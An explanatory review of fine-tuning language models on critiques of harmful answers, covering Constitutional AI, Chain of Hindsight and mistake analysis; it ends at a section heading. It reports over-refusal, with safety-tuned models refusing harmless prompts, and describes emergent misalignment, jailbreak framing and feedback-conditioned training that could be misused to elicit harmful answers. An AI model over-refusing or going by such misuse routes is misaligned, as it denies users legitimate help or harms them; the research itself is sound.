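# Using critiques of faulty responses in supervised fine-tuning to make language models safer

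## What it means to train a model on a critique of a bad answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on smaller sets of chosen examples so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of this further training. The developer supplies requests with written answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the model more likely to produce those answers, token by token.

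The method became a standard first step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts before using human rankings and reinforcement learning (training against a score).

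In supervised fine-tuning for safety, the written answers are nearly always good ones that refuse a harmful request or give a warning. Since 2022, researchers have also used bad answers, pairing each with a critique, a written explanation of what is wrong with it.

The running example here is a mild one from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022). A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The harmful answer recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack. The critique is that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The good answer strongly advises against it and mentions that it could lead to legal trouble.

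### The loss and the tokens it counts

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For one request $x$ and one target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to the next token of the target, after the request and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. A token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the training pressure is greatest where the target surprises the model. For safety training, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, average this loss over a pool that joins general instruction data with harmful requests and their refusals.

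The request is context, so it appears in the formula only to the right of the bar. It affects every prediction the model makes, but the loss has no term for predicting the request itself. The target tokens are the answer's tokens. In the wifi example, good-answer fine-tuning computes the loss on the advice against hacking and not on the user's question.

This split is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on three datasets with 35 different weightings of prompt and response tokens. Averaged over five general benchmarks, the usual setting (zero weight for the prompt, full weight for the response) was never the best, and the best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average. This figure overstates the advantage of other weightings because it compares the best of 35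 runs with one fixed choice, and none of the benchmarks measures safety. Still, developers choose how much each part of the text counts toward the loss, and that choice matters when they train on critiques.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists two common ways to train on conversations with several turns. Developers can count only the last assistant turn in the loss, or count every assistant turn and leave out the user's. Either works when all the answers are good. But if a developer stores the wifi example as a conversation, with the harmful answer as the assistant's first turn and the critique as its second, counting every assistant turn trains the model to recommend VeryEasyHack.

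### What good answers leave out

Any method that uses critiques has to improve on ordinary safety data, which work even in small amounts. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from a collection of hostile prompts, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals. For instance, GPT-3.5 answered an instruction to write a guide to breaking into a house with an apology and an offer of lawful help. The researchers then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 general instructions, and found that 500 to 1,000 pairs were enough to make the models' answers substantially less harmful.

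The complaint against fine-tuning on good answers is that it shows a model what to say but never what is wrong with the alternatives. *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the exclusive focus on optimal responses a key limitation of SFT. The loss does push against the alternatives, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one and raising the target's probability lowers the rest. But it doesn't distinguish bad alternatives from good ones. It pushes down each alternative token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, in proportion to that token's current probability. A token that would begin instructions for breaking in is therefore pushed down as much as an equally probable one that would begin another good refusal.

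Preference training, which includes InstructGPT's later steps, does use worse answers, but it usually reduces the judgment to a ranking or a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this loses a lot of information. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become a reward of 0.8. A score can mark the VeryEasyHack answer as bad, but it can't include the reason, which is that the wifi belongs to somebody else.

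The obvious remedy is to put the bad answers into the training data, but a model that trains on harmful text may learn to produce it. Chen and colleagues raise this risk for both SFT and reinforcement learning, though they cite earlier work and do not test it themselves. Later research on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave far outside that set, strengthens the concern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as an easy way for bad actors to misalign a model "across the board".

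The size of the risk depends on whether the harmful text is a target or context. If the VeryEasyHack answer is a target, training makes every token of it more probable after that request. If it is context, it still influences training, because the parameters change to better predict the text that follows it, but no term in the loss rewards the model for writing the harmful answer. Using the answer only as context is therefore safer, though it doesn't guarantee safety.

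### Four places for a critique

Researchers have used the critique as a training target, as context for another target, as a tool for writing a better answer, and as part of the model's own reasoning before it replies. The table uses the wifi example to show which text the loss is computed on in each case. The context case has two rows because the target can be either a good answer or the bad one.

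| Place of the critique | Context (no loss) | Target tokens (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| None (good-answer fine-tuning) | wifi request | advice against hacking |
| Training target | wifi request, VeryEasyHack answer | critique |
| Context for a better answer | wifi request, critique | advice against hacking |
| Context for the answer it describes | critique, wifi request | VeryEasyHack answer |
| Tool for rewriting, then discarded | wifi request | advice against hacking |
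| The model's own reasoning | wifi request | summary of the VeryEasyHack answer, critique, advice against hacking |

When the critique is the target, the model is given the request and the harmful answer and learns to write the objection about privacy and the law. Chen and colleagues' mistake analysis adds examples of this kind to ordinary safety data. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) makes the critique the only target, and proposes this method for reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics. The method maximises $\log P(c \mid [x; y])$, where $c$ is the critique and $[x; y]$ is the question followed by a response that may be wrong. Users will ask the finished model for help with wifi and will hardly ever ask it to review somebody else's answer, so practice at criticising has to carry over to answering. The loss does not guarantee that it will.

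When the critique is used as context, the model is trained to produce an answer with the critique in its input. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, describes one form of this as a triple of input, critique of a first response, and revised output. The loss is computed only on the revised output.

Luo and colleagues place the feedback before the request and train the model to produce the answer that drew that feedback, whether good or bad. After training, the user puts praise in the feedback slot and should get the sort of answer that earns praise. In the wifi case, the critique and the request would be the context, and the VeryEasyHack answer would be the target. The loss would include the harmful tokens, but only when the context contains a critique condemning them. Luo and colleagues note that supplying negative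 feedback would produce poor answers, which they say is rarely useful. In a safety setting, it seems that someone could discover this and use it to get harmful answers.

A related earlier method, described in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), joins several outputs and their feedback into one sequence and averages the loss over the last output only. The model can then lower the loss by copying an earlier output instead of learning the task. To counter this, the method randomly hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

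Luo and colleagues use terms from robotics to distinguish these objectives. Plain SFT is behaviour cloning, which imitates an action. Critique fine-tuning resembles forward dynamics, which predicts the consequence of an action. Their own method resembles inverse dynamics, which infers the action that would produce a desired consequence.

A critique can also be used only before training, to improve the answers the model is trained on. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, and the fine-tuning uses only the final revision. The loss is therefore the same as in fine-tuning on good answers. Any benefit must come from the quality of the rewritten answers, because the fine-tuning examples contain neither the original answer nor the critique. The method's success therefore doesn't show whether a model gains from training on bad answers and the reasons against them.

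The last option is for the model to write the critique itself each time it replies. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models to briefly summarize the answer they would naturally give, check that summary against safety policies, and then write the final answer. The user sees only the final answer. For the wifi request, the model would summarize an answer recommending the app, find that it conflicts with the policies, and decline.

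This closes the gap between criticising and answering, since the critique is available when the model answers. It also puts harmful text among the training targets, because the model has to write the summary too. Cao and colleagues obtained the harmful material from an uncensored model and kept only responses that a classifier had judged unsafe. They suggest that providers hide the reasoning from users, and report that a further stage of reinforcement learning makes the summaries themselves safe.

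### Measuring the result

The simplest safety measure is the harmless rate, the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge rates harmless. The judge is usually another language model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 and had human annotators verify the results. Attack success rate is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that draw a harmful answer. A jailbreak prompt disguises a harmful request to get it past the model's safety training, for example by wrapping the wifi question in a story about a novelist who needs authentic detail. Some papers, including Cao and colleagues', report the complement of the attack success rate, called the defence success rate.

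All these figures depend on the classifier used to judge the responses. Cao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without extra training, on plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack. Its average defence success rate was 50% according to Llama Guard and 65% according to the HarmBench classifier. A difference of a few points between two papers that used different classifiers therefore means very little.

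Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Lu and colleagues give the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. A model with the same fault might refuse to help someone find out which devices are on their own wifi. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, uses harmless prompts with alarming wording.

Safety figures on their own are easy to inflate. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would have a perfect harmless rate but, as Bai and colleagues observe, would be completely useless. Cao and colleagues' comparison includes a less extreme case. STAIR-DPO, a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raised the average defence success rate from 50% to 82%, as measured by Llama Guard, but it accepted only 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 93.6% for the original model.

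Chen and colleagues guard against empty refusals by also scoring how helpful the replies to harmful requests are. This is sensible, but it cannot detect refusals of harmless requests, and neither can a general test of helpfulness. Bianchi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained with 2,000 safety examples, did no worse on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, than the version trained with none. Yet it gave exaggerated-safety replies to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, a problem that harmfulness scores and AlpacaEval alone would not have revealed.

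Lu and colleagues repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe on newer models with 1,000 refusals. Defence success passed 90% on two of the three models, while refusals of harmless look-alike prompts passed 20%, and the two rates rose together during training. Their explanation is that training on one prompt changes the response to another in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two internally, and it processes harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes very similarly. A higher rate of harmless responses can therefore mean that a model has become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, or only that it has learned to refuse more often. To credit critiques with an improvement, a study must also report the over-refusal rate, so that the second explanation can be ruled out.

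## 2022 and early 2023: critiques used to rewrite answers, and feedback written into training text

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to write critiques of faulty summaries, not of harmful answers. They were worried about oversight because people who rate a model's output miss some of its flaws, and a model trained on those ratings may learn to produce the flaws that raters miss. A second model that points out flaws might help the raters.

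The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is about a king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. When asked for the story's setting, the model answers that it is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should have mentioned the video game.

Contractors wrote examples of several related tasks, and the team fine-tuned one model on all of them. The model learned to answer the question, say whether an answer had flaws, write a critique, judge whether a critique was helpful, and rewrite an answer with or without a critique. For summaries, the training set held 6,235 answers, 15,277 critiques and 14,323 rewrites. The loss counted only the text the contractors had written. In a critique example, the passage, the question and the flawed answer were context, and the critique was the target.

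So researchers were already training models on critiques of bad answers in 2022, outside safety. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both answer and criticise, so that when criticising it could recognise any mistake it could recognise when answering. They did not compare its summaries with those of a model trained on summaries alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether training a model to criticise improves its answers.

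Raters who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none. When a contractor had planted a flaw in a summary, raters with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them.

### Answering, judging and criticising

It is natural to expect that a model can spot errors that it can't avoid, just as checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues tested this by measuring three skills on one scale. They sampled two answers to the same question from a model and picked one of them in different ways:

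- For generation (G), they picked at random.
- For discrimination (D), they picked the answer to which the model gave the lower probability of having a flaw.
- For critiquing (C), the model criticised both answers, a human judged whether each critique was valid and how severe it was, and the answer with the less damaging critique won.

The quality of the chosen answers then measures each skill, for example by how often a chosen answer beats an ordinary sample from the same model. Choosing at random scores 50%, and a perfect judge choosing between two answers scores at most 75%.

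On summaries, D and C both beat G, so the models could find fault with their own answers. D also beat C by about the same amount at every model size, so the models could tell that an answer was flawed more reliably than they could name the flaw. On addition problems and multiple-choice reading comprehension, however, C beat D, probably because a program with access to the correct answers checked each critique, which gave C outside help that D lacked.

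The gap on summaries may not come entirely from flaws that the model detected but didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of a contractor whose answers are often flawed, and predict a flaw without having found one. Still, the result complicates the case for critiques. A model's critique can give the reason for a judgment, which a score leaves out, but it can also omit something that the model's yes-or-no answer would have captured.

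Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. Raters found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries but more than 30% of the strongest model's. OpenAI reports in a short account, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing.

### Training on the rewritten answer

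A developer can also use a critique to produce a better answer, then train on that answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) did this with human-written critiques in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. InstructGPT summarized 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote feedback on each summary. The model then used the feedback to write 20 new versions of each summary. A separate program represented each text as a vector and chose the version closest to the feedback. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen summaries, with only the post as context.

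Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model fine-tuned on rewrites 57% of the time when the alternative came from the same model fine-tuned on the first drafts. The test used only 100 posts and the standard error was 5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence for a modest improvement. The evidence that feedback improved the rewriting is much stronger. The chosen rewrites addressed at least one of the human's points 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model rewrote its summary without seeing the feedback.

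In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with hired annotators and up to 5,000 posts. Choosing the version closest to the feedback no longer worked better than choosing at random, perhaps because many different people wrote the feedback this time. The team instead asked a model whether each version incorporated the feedback. At every dataset size, fine-tuning on the chosen rewrites worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries.

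The method with critiques did well in this comparison with fine-tuning on good answers. But the model trained on good answers in both cases, so the experiment shows only that feedback can be a good way to obtain them.

### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

In late 2022 Anthropic applied the same pattern to harmful answers and left out the human critic. Bai and colleagues supplied written principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples. The model did the rest itself. The procedure has five steps:

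1. The team gives a harmful request to a model trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone, and samples an answer. Because nobody has trained this model to avoid harm, it often complies.
2. The team draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for criticising and one for revising. The model follows the first instruction and writes a critique of its answer.
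3. The model follows the second instruction and writes a revised answer, with the request, the old answer and the critique all in its context.
4. The revised answer takes the place of the old one, and the team repeats steps 2 and 3 with a newly drawn principle. Each request gets four revisions.
5. The team pairs the revisions with the original request and fine-tunes a model on these pairs. This is a pretrained model, not the helpful one that wrote the answers.

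Many of the principles refer in general terms to harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. Others are narrower, such as one about whether the answer is suitable for young children and another about whether it sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist would say. The worked examples were necessary because the model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, or the reverse.

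People trying to provoke bad behaviour in earlier exercises had written 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model generated another 140,335. With four revisions per request, this gave about 731,000 training answers. To keep the model useful, the team added about 271,000 ordinary answers from the helpful model. The paper's introduction describes fine-tuning on the final revisions, but its methods section specifies the revisions from every round.

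The fine-tuning examples leave out the critique. Some of its content survives in the revision, which in the wifi example repeats the points about privacy and the law, but there those points serve as reasons to refuse the request. The model gets no practice at finding what is wrong with an answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the answer goes through four rounds of critique and revision. The first answer recommends going at busy hours and taking small items such as candy and batteries. The first critique objects that this is practical advice for committing a crime and adds a more doubtful complaint about the effect of stolen candy on poorer communities. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and it would already be a good training answer. The second critique calls it perfect. The fourth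 critique, which seems to come from the principle about young children, objects that discussing illegality frankly may be too intense for them. The last revision therefore still says that stealing is wrong but no longer mentions that it is illegal.

Bai and colleagues found more generally that the first revision nearly always removed most of the harm, and later ones changed less. A preference model, trained to predict human ratings, scored the answers higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness with each revision. The team warns that high scores from such a model are less reliable. They also found that using more principles made the revisions more varied but didn't raise the harmlessness scores.

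After the supervised stage, crowdworkers rated the fine-tuned model as more harmless but less helpful than the helpful model. A model trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings of both qualities scored higher on both. Anthropic used the supervised stage mainly to prepare the model for a reinforcement learning stage, which improved harmlessness much further. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the critiques. To measure that, Anthropic would have had to fine-tune a second model on good answers to the same requests, obtained without critiques.

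### Were the critiques necessary?

Bai and colleagues ran part of that test. They skipped the critique and told the model to revise its answer directly, then scored both kinds of revision with the same harmlessness preference model. Revisions written after a critique scored higher for small models and about the same for large ones. For the large models, the paper's main text reports no noticeable difference, but the graph's caption says that critiques are "always slightly better".

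The scores are for the revisions only. The team did not train separate models on critiqued and direct revisions, so a small difference in the answers might have grown or disappeared in training. Bai and colleagues still kept the critiques in their main experiments because they thought critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms, though they did not test the second idea.

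The critiques may have added so little for two reasons. First, when the team read samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, they found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated. Second, the instruction to revise typically tells the model to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content, so a capable model that reads its own VeryEasyHack answer next to that instruction hardly needs a separate critique to identify the problem.

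Saunders and colleagues had found something similar with summaries. Their large models improved their answers with or without a critique, and their small models did not improve them either way. Rewriting with a critique beat direct rewriting only when the team sampled several critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. When the team also sampled several direct rewrites and kept the best, direct rewriting seemed to do better than rewriting with the chosen critique.

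In Saunders and colleagues' results, the largest models tended to do better when they rewrote answers directly, without a critique first. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, interpret both that paper and Constitutional AI as showing this, but in Constitutional AI the largest model's critiqued revisions were at least as good as its direct ones.

Their own work suggests that the weak point was the critic. GPT-3 responded very well to correct critiques, so they left it unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a separate critic, less than one two-hundredth of its size, rewarding the critic when GPT-3's rewritten output resembled a reference answer. On summaries, everyday plans and alphabetical sorting, this improved text-similarity scores by up to 10% relative to other ways of producing critiques. None of these tasks concerns safety, but the result fits with Scheurer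 and colleagues' finding that human feedback greatly changed what a model rewrote. A good critique contains information that the model would otherwise have missed, which the self-critiques of 2022 seldom did, at least for models large enough to rewrite well.

### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, from the University of California, Berkeley, keeps the bad answer in the training text. Each training example is a single sequence containing a request, a worse answer and a better answer, with a short phrase of feedback before each answer. For the wifi request, the sequence would be the request, "Bad:", the VeryEasyHack answer, "Good:" and the advice against hacking. Prompts to the finished model end with "Good", and the model should continue with the better kind of answer.

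The idea is that the model learns from the contrast. To predict the better answer, it can use the worse one as a guide to what "good" excludes. The team did not collect written criticism for this. They took existing datasets in which people had chosen between two outputs, and turned each choice into words with templates. Some templates are as short as "good" and "worse". Longer ones include "a bad summary is" and "you are a respectful and unbiased assistant". No template gives a reason. (Three of those in the appendix attach the praise to the worse answer, presumably by mistake.)

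The feedback phrases bear no loss, because training the model to write them would interfere with its answers. With $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the whole sequence, the loss is in effect

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a token in one of the answers and 0 for a token of feedback. By this formula, the worse answer is a target as well as the better one. The accompanying text, however, describes averaging the loss over the last answer only. Even on that reading the worse answer is sometimes a target, because the templates come in both orders and some put it last. A model trained on the wifi example this way would get practice at writing the VeryEasyHack answer, though only after a label that condemns it.

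The two answers in a pair are often very similar, particularly in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, so the method hides some of the earlier tokens to discourage copying. The team also added a loss term for predicting ordinary pretraining text to protect the model's general abilities, and did the same for the baselines.

They trained on summaries, answers to questions and Anthropic's conversations, starting from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the OPT family. The main baselines were SFT on the preferred answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two other baselines also used the bad answers. Conditional SFT trains on one answer at a time with its label in front, and SFT with unlikelihood training adds a loss that lowers the probability of the tokens in bad answers. The team hired 75 people to compare outputs in pairs. The table shows which replies in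 a conversation they judged more harmless.

| Chain of Hindsight compared with | Other model better | Tie | Chain of Hindsight better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 14.5% | 35.9% | 49.6% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 18.6% | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| Conditional SFT | 22.4% | 35.2% | 42.4% |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 14.5% | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.9% | 38.8% | 40.3% |

Chain of Hindsight also won every comparison on helpfulness, but by smaller margins. It beat SFT 34.7% to 19.6% and reinforcement learning 33.4% to 25.8%. On summaries, it beat SFT 44.0% to 28.2% and reinforcement learning 45.3% to 30.8% on average. The smallest models did slightly worse on summaries with Chain of Hindsight than with SFT, and its advantage appeared as the models grew.

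These were good results for early 2023, and the win over SFT on harmlessness is the closest thing to evidence from this period that training on bad answers adds something to training on good ones. The comparison with conditional SFT makes this more convincing because that baseline also trained on labeled bad answers, so seeing both answers together seems to have helped. Unlikelihood training lost to Chain of Hindsight by a wider margin than the pretrained model did, so merely lowering the probability of bad answers was no substitute.

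However, the SFT baseline was weak. It learned from whichever of two model outputs people had preferred, and the better of two answers may still be poor. The team's comparison with Koala shows how much the quality of the good answers matters. Koala, a chatbot fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, performed about as well as Chain of Hindsight without using any bad answers. ChatGPT was a much stronger source than the models behind the preference data. A model trained on both the ChatGPT conversations and the good and bad pairs beat Koala. This suggests that bad answers can help even when the good ones are of high quality, but the combined model also had more training data, and the comparison was about general quality, not safety.

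The harmlessness test was also mild. The team took existing conversations and replaced the assistant's replies with the model's own, so nobody tried to provoke the model as it responded. They didn't measure attack success or over-refusal. A model that had simply become more cautious could have won many of the harmlessness comparisons, although its better helpfulness ratings make that explanation less likely.

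To test whether the wording of the feedback mattered, the team trained a version with plain good and bad labels and compared its summaries with those of the full method. In the results table, the full method won 15.1% of comparisons, the plain version won 10.6%, and 74.3% were ties. (The text gives the wins as 14.1% and 11.6%.) The plain version also beat reinforcement learning, by 42.4% to 32.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing a good answer and a bad one together, and very little from the extra words. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the extra words were generic ("a good summary is"). A written critique of the particular answer might have helped more. The paper mentions open-ended human feedback as a possibility, but the team did not try it.

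### No training in explaining harm

Constitutional AI and Chain of Hindsight each had part of what a model would need to learn why a harmful answer is harmful. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's model wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations of why answers were harmful, which the team used to improve the answers but left out of the fine-tuning. In Chain of Hindsight, the Berkeley team kept bad answers in the training text, but labelled them without giving reasons and excluded the labels from the loss. Saunders and colleagues had shown that a model can learn to write critiques by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but their critiques were about missing details and factual errors in summaries.

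In a footnote, Bai and colleagues cite both Saunders and colleagues and the first paper by Scheurer and colleagues, and suggest training AI systems to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate AI behaviour. They leave this to future work.

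## October 2023: how mistake analysis works and why it might

In October 2023, Chen and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab trained a model on ordinary safety data plus examples in which it reads a harmful answer and explains what is wrong with it. They called this method mistake analysis and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2024.

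### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. The team collects harmful answers to harmful requests. Some come from an existing dataset. Others come from a model with little safety training, which the team instructs to answer badly on purpose.
2. A model reads each request with its harmful answer and writes a critique. Its prompt contains a hint that the answer may be harmful, unethical or offensive, and asks it to explain why.
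3. The team fine-tunes the model to write the same critiques without the hint, from a neutral prompt that only asks about the quality of the answer. The training data also include ordinary helpful instructions and good answers to the harmful requests.
4. When people use the finished model, the prompt includes a reminder to give a harmless, ethical and inoffensive answer.

For the main experiment, the team took 10,260 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two answers to each request and a label for the more harmful one. They either used the more harmful answer or replaced it with one from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Alpaca's developers had fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples of helpfulness and none of safety, so it gave harmful answers 47% of the time without encouragement and 72% with it.

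The training data also includes Alpaca's 52,000 helpful examples. Each harmful request appears twice in the data, once with a good answer as the target and once with a harmful answer as context and a critique of that answer as the target. Critiques make up about one training example in seven.

If $D$ is the set of ordinary pairs, both helpful and harmless, and $M$ is the set of harmful requests $x$ with a harmful answer $y^-$ and its critique $c$, the loss is

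$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y^-,c)\in M}\log \pi_\theta(c\mid x, y^-)$$

The first sum alone is good-answer fine-tuning, so the second is everything that mistake analysis adds. The harmful answer appears only as context.

Chen and colleagues describe the method as needing no external models or human annotations, which is true of the critiques, since Alpaca can write them about its own answers. But the method also needs good answers, and in the main experiment these came from a dataset that people had curated.

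The critiques vary in quality. One harmful answer from PKU-SafeRLHF explains how to hack a school's grading system. According to Alpaca's critique, this could expose staff members' login details and lead to unfair results. A short refusal would probably mention neither risk. A critique of advice on stealing a friend's tyres is weaker. It calls the advice unethical partly because it "goes against the instructions given", although the advice does what the user asked. Another critique faults an abusive answer about overweight people for not critiquing the assistant's response, but that was the critic's task. A model fine-tuned on these critiques learns their errors as well as their reasons.

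### Does a model criticise better than it answers?

The method relies on the model being better at criticising answers than at writing them. To check this, Chen and colleagues drew 500 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and gave them to Alpaca, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Each model answered the requests and then criticised its own answers. GPT-4 scored every answer and every critique from 1 to 10, and people checked the scores.

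All three models scored higher for their critiques than for their answers. GPT-3 averaged 8.3 for critiques and 7.5 for answers. In one example, a user asked how to insult an imam, and Alpaca scored 1 for suggesting several insults. It scored 10 for its critique, in which it said that the answer could incite religious and ethnic hatred and recommended more respectful wording.

The comparison favours the critic in two ways. First, the critic gets a hint. On their conference slides, Chen and colleagues say that criticising is easier "when provided with clear analysis guidance", and in the example beside this claim they ask the model why the answer is potentially harmful. The model had no comparable hint when it answered. A fairer test would have reminded it to be harmless before it answered, as step 4 does, which might have narrowed the gap.

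The scores also measure different things. Saunders and colleagues compared judging, criticising and answering on one scale, by the quality of the answers each skill picked out. Here, an 8 for a critique is not comparable to an 8 for an answer, and a critique can score fairly well even when its verdict is wrong. When asked for a favourite insult, GPT-3 supplied one and scored 1. In its critique, it wrote that the insult was neither harmful nor offensive, but added that some people might be hurt. The critique scored 6. GPT-3.5 declined to help someone who asked about pushing a climber off a mountain and suggested that the user seek support, which scored 2. In its critique, it wrote that this refusal appeared to encourage harmful and possibly illegal behaviour. That critique also scored 6.

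The study shows that these models could often comment sensibly on a harmful answer when told to look for harm. It is much weaker evidence that they could recognise harm more reliably than they could avoid producing it.

The second half of the study tested the hint directly. The team gave the same three models the dataset's own bad answers to the 500 requests and asked for two critiques of each answer, one with the hint and one without. For every model, the critique with the hint won more often than it lost. When an answer gave out a film executive's home address, Alpaca's whole critique without the hint was that the answer was correct, but with the hint it pointed out that publishing a private person's address could put them in physical danger. Without the hint, GPT-3 praised instructions for using brass knuckles as comprehensive ("Good job!"), but with the hint it mentioned that the weapon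 is illegal.

### Giving the hint and taking it away

These examples explain why step 2 includes the hint. A critic has to decide whether an answer is harmful and then explain why. Alpaca is poor at the first task but reasonably good at the second, and the hint lets it skip the first. The team already has reason to think the answer is bad, because they either picked the worse answer from a labelled pair or asked for a bad one themselves.

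In training, the hint would be counterproductive because the model could predict most of the critique's verdict from the prompt without considering the answer. Suppose the model gives the word "harmful" a probability of 0.9 with the hint and 0.1 without it. The word then adds 0.1 to the loss with the hint and 2.3 without it. Removing the hint therefore trains the model more on judging the answer, the ability that Alpaca lacked. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to assess the answer by its own values, and their experiments favoured leaving the hint out.

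The hint makes a model that is poor at judging answers decent at it, and the fine-tuning is meant to make that improvement permanent. The model learns to write without the hint what it could previously write only with it. This is why a model that can already criticise its own answers can still learn from its own critiques.

Removing the hint still leaves the model an easy shortcut. The method adds critiques of harmful answers only, so the text that follows the neutral prompt in training is nearly always a condemnation. Many of the critiques begin with the removed hint's wording, calling the answer "potentially harmful, unethical or offensive". A model could lower its loss considerably by learning to begin every critique this way, whatever the answer.

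The opposite error, finding fault with acceptable answers, is also possible. Just over a quarter of the answers Alpaca wrote when asked to misbehave were not harmful. Unless someone removes these before step 2, the hint may lead the critic to find fault with them, and step 3 would then train the model on those critiques.

### The argument from Bayes' theorem

A model that critiques answers perfectly would not necessarily write better ones. Chen and colleagues connect the two skills using Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of a cause given its evidence to the probability of the evidence given its cause.

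Let $X$ be the request, $Y$ the answer, and $T$ a tag that is either "harmful" or "harmless". The theorem states that

$$p(T\mid Y,X) = \frac{p(Y\mid X,T)\;p(T\mid X)}{p(Y\mid X)}$$

The left side is the probability that a critic who sees a request and an answer assigns a given tag. On the right, $p(Y\mid X,T)$ is the probability that an author who knows the tag in advance writes that answer. $p(T\mid X)$ is the probability that the request gets the kind of answer the tag names, harmful or harmless, and $p(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer when no tag is specified.

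Chen and colleagues reduce this to

$$p(T\mid Y,X) \propto p(Y\mid X,T)$$

The paper treats the critique as step-by-step reasoning that leads to the tag, so training on critiques improves the left side. By the proportionality, it should improve the right side too. The reminder in step 4 then sets $T$ to "harmless", and the model should write an answer that it would itself judge harmless.

The shorter formula holds only if the two missing factors stay constant. The paper argues that $p(T\mid X)$ is constant because the request is random and therefore independent of the tag. This can't be right as stated. A request for a pancake recipe almost never leads to a harmful answer, whereas Alpaca's answers to the requests in PKU-SafeRLHF were harmful nearly half the time. The mistake has little effect on the argument, however, because the argument can be made for one request at a time, so differences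 between requests don't matter.

The other factor, $p(Y\mid X)$, matters more. It is the model's ordinary behaviour, and the argument holds only if it stays the same while the critic improves. Otherwise a change on the left could show up in $p(Y\mid X)$ instead of in the answers the model gives under the reminder. But $p(Y\mid X)$ also describes the answers a user gets without a reminder, which most people would expect safety training to change.

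### A test with numbers

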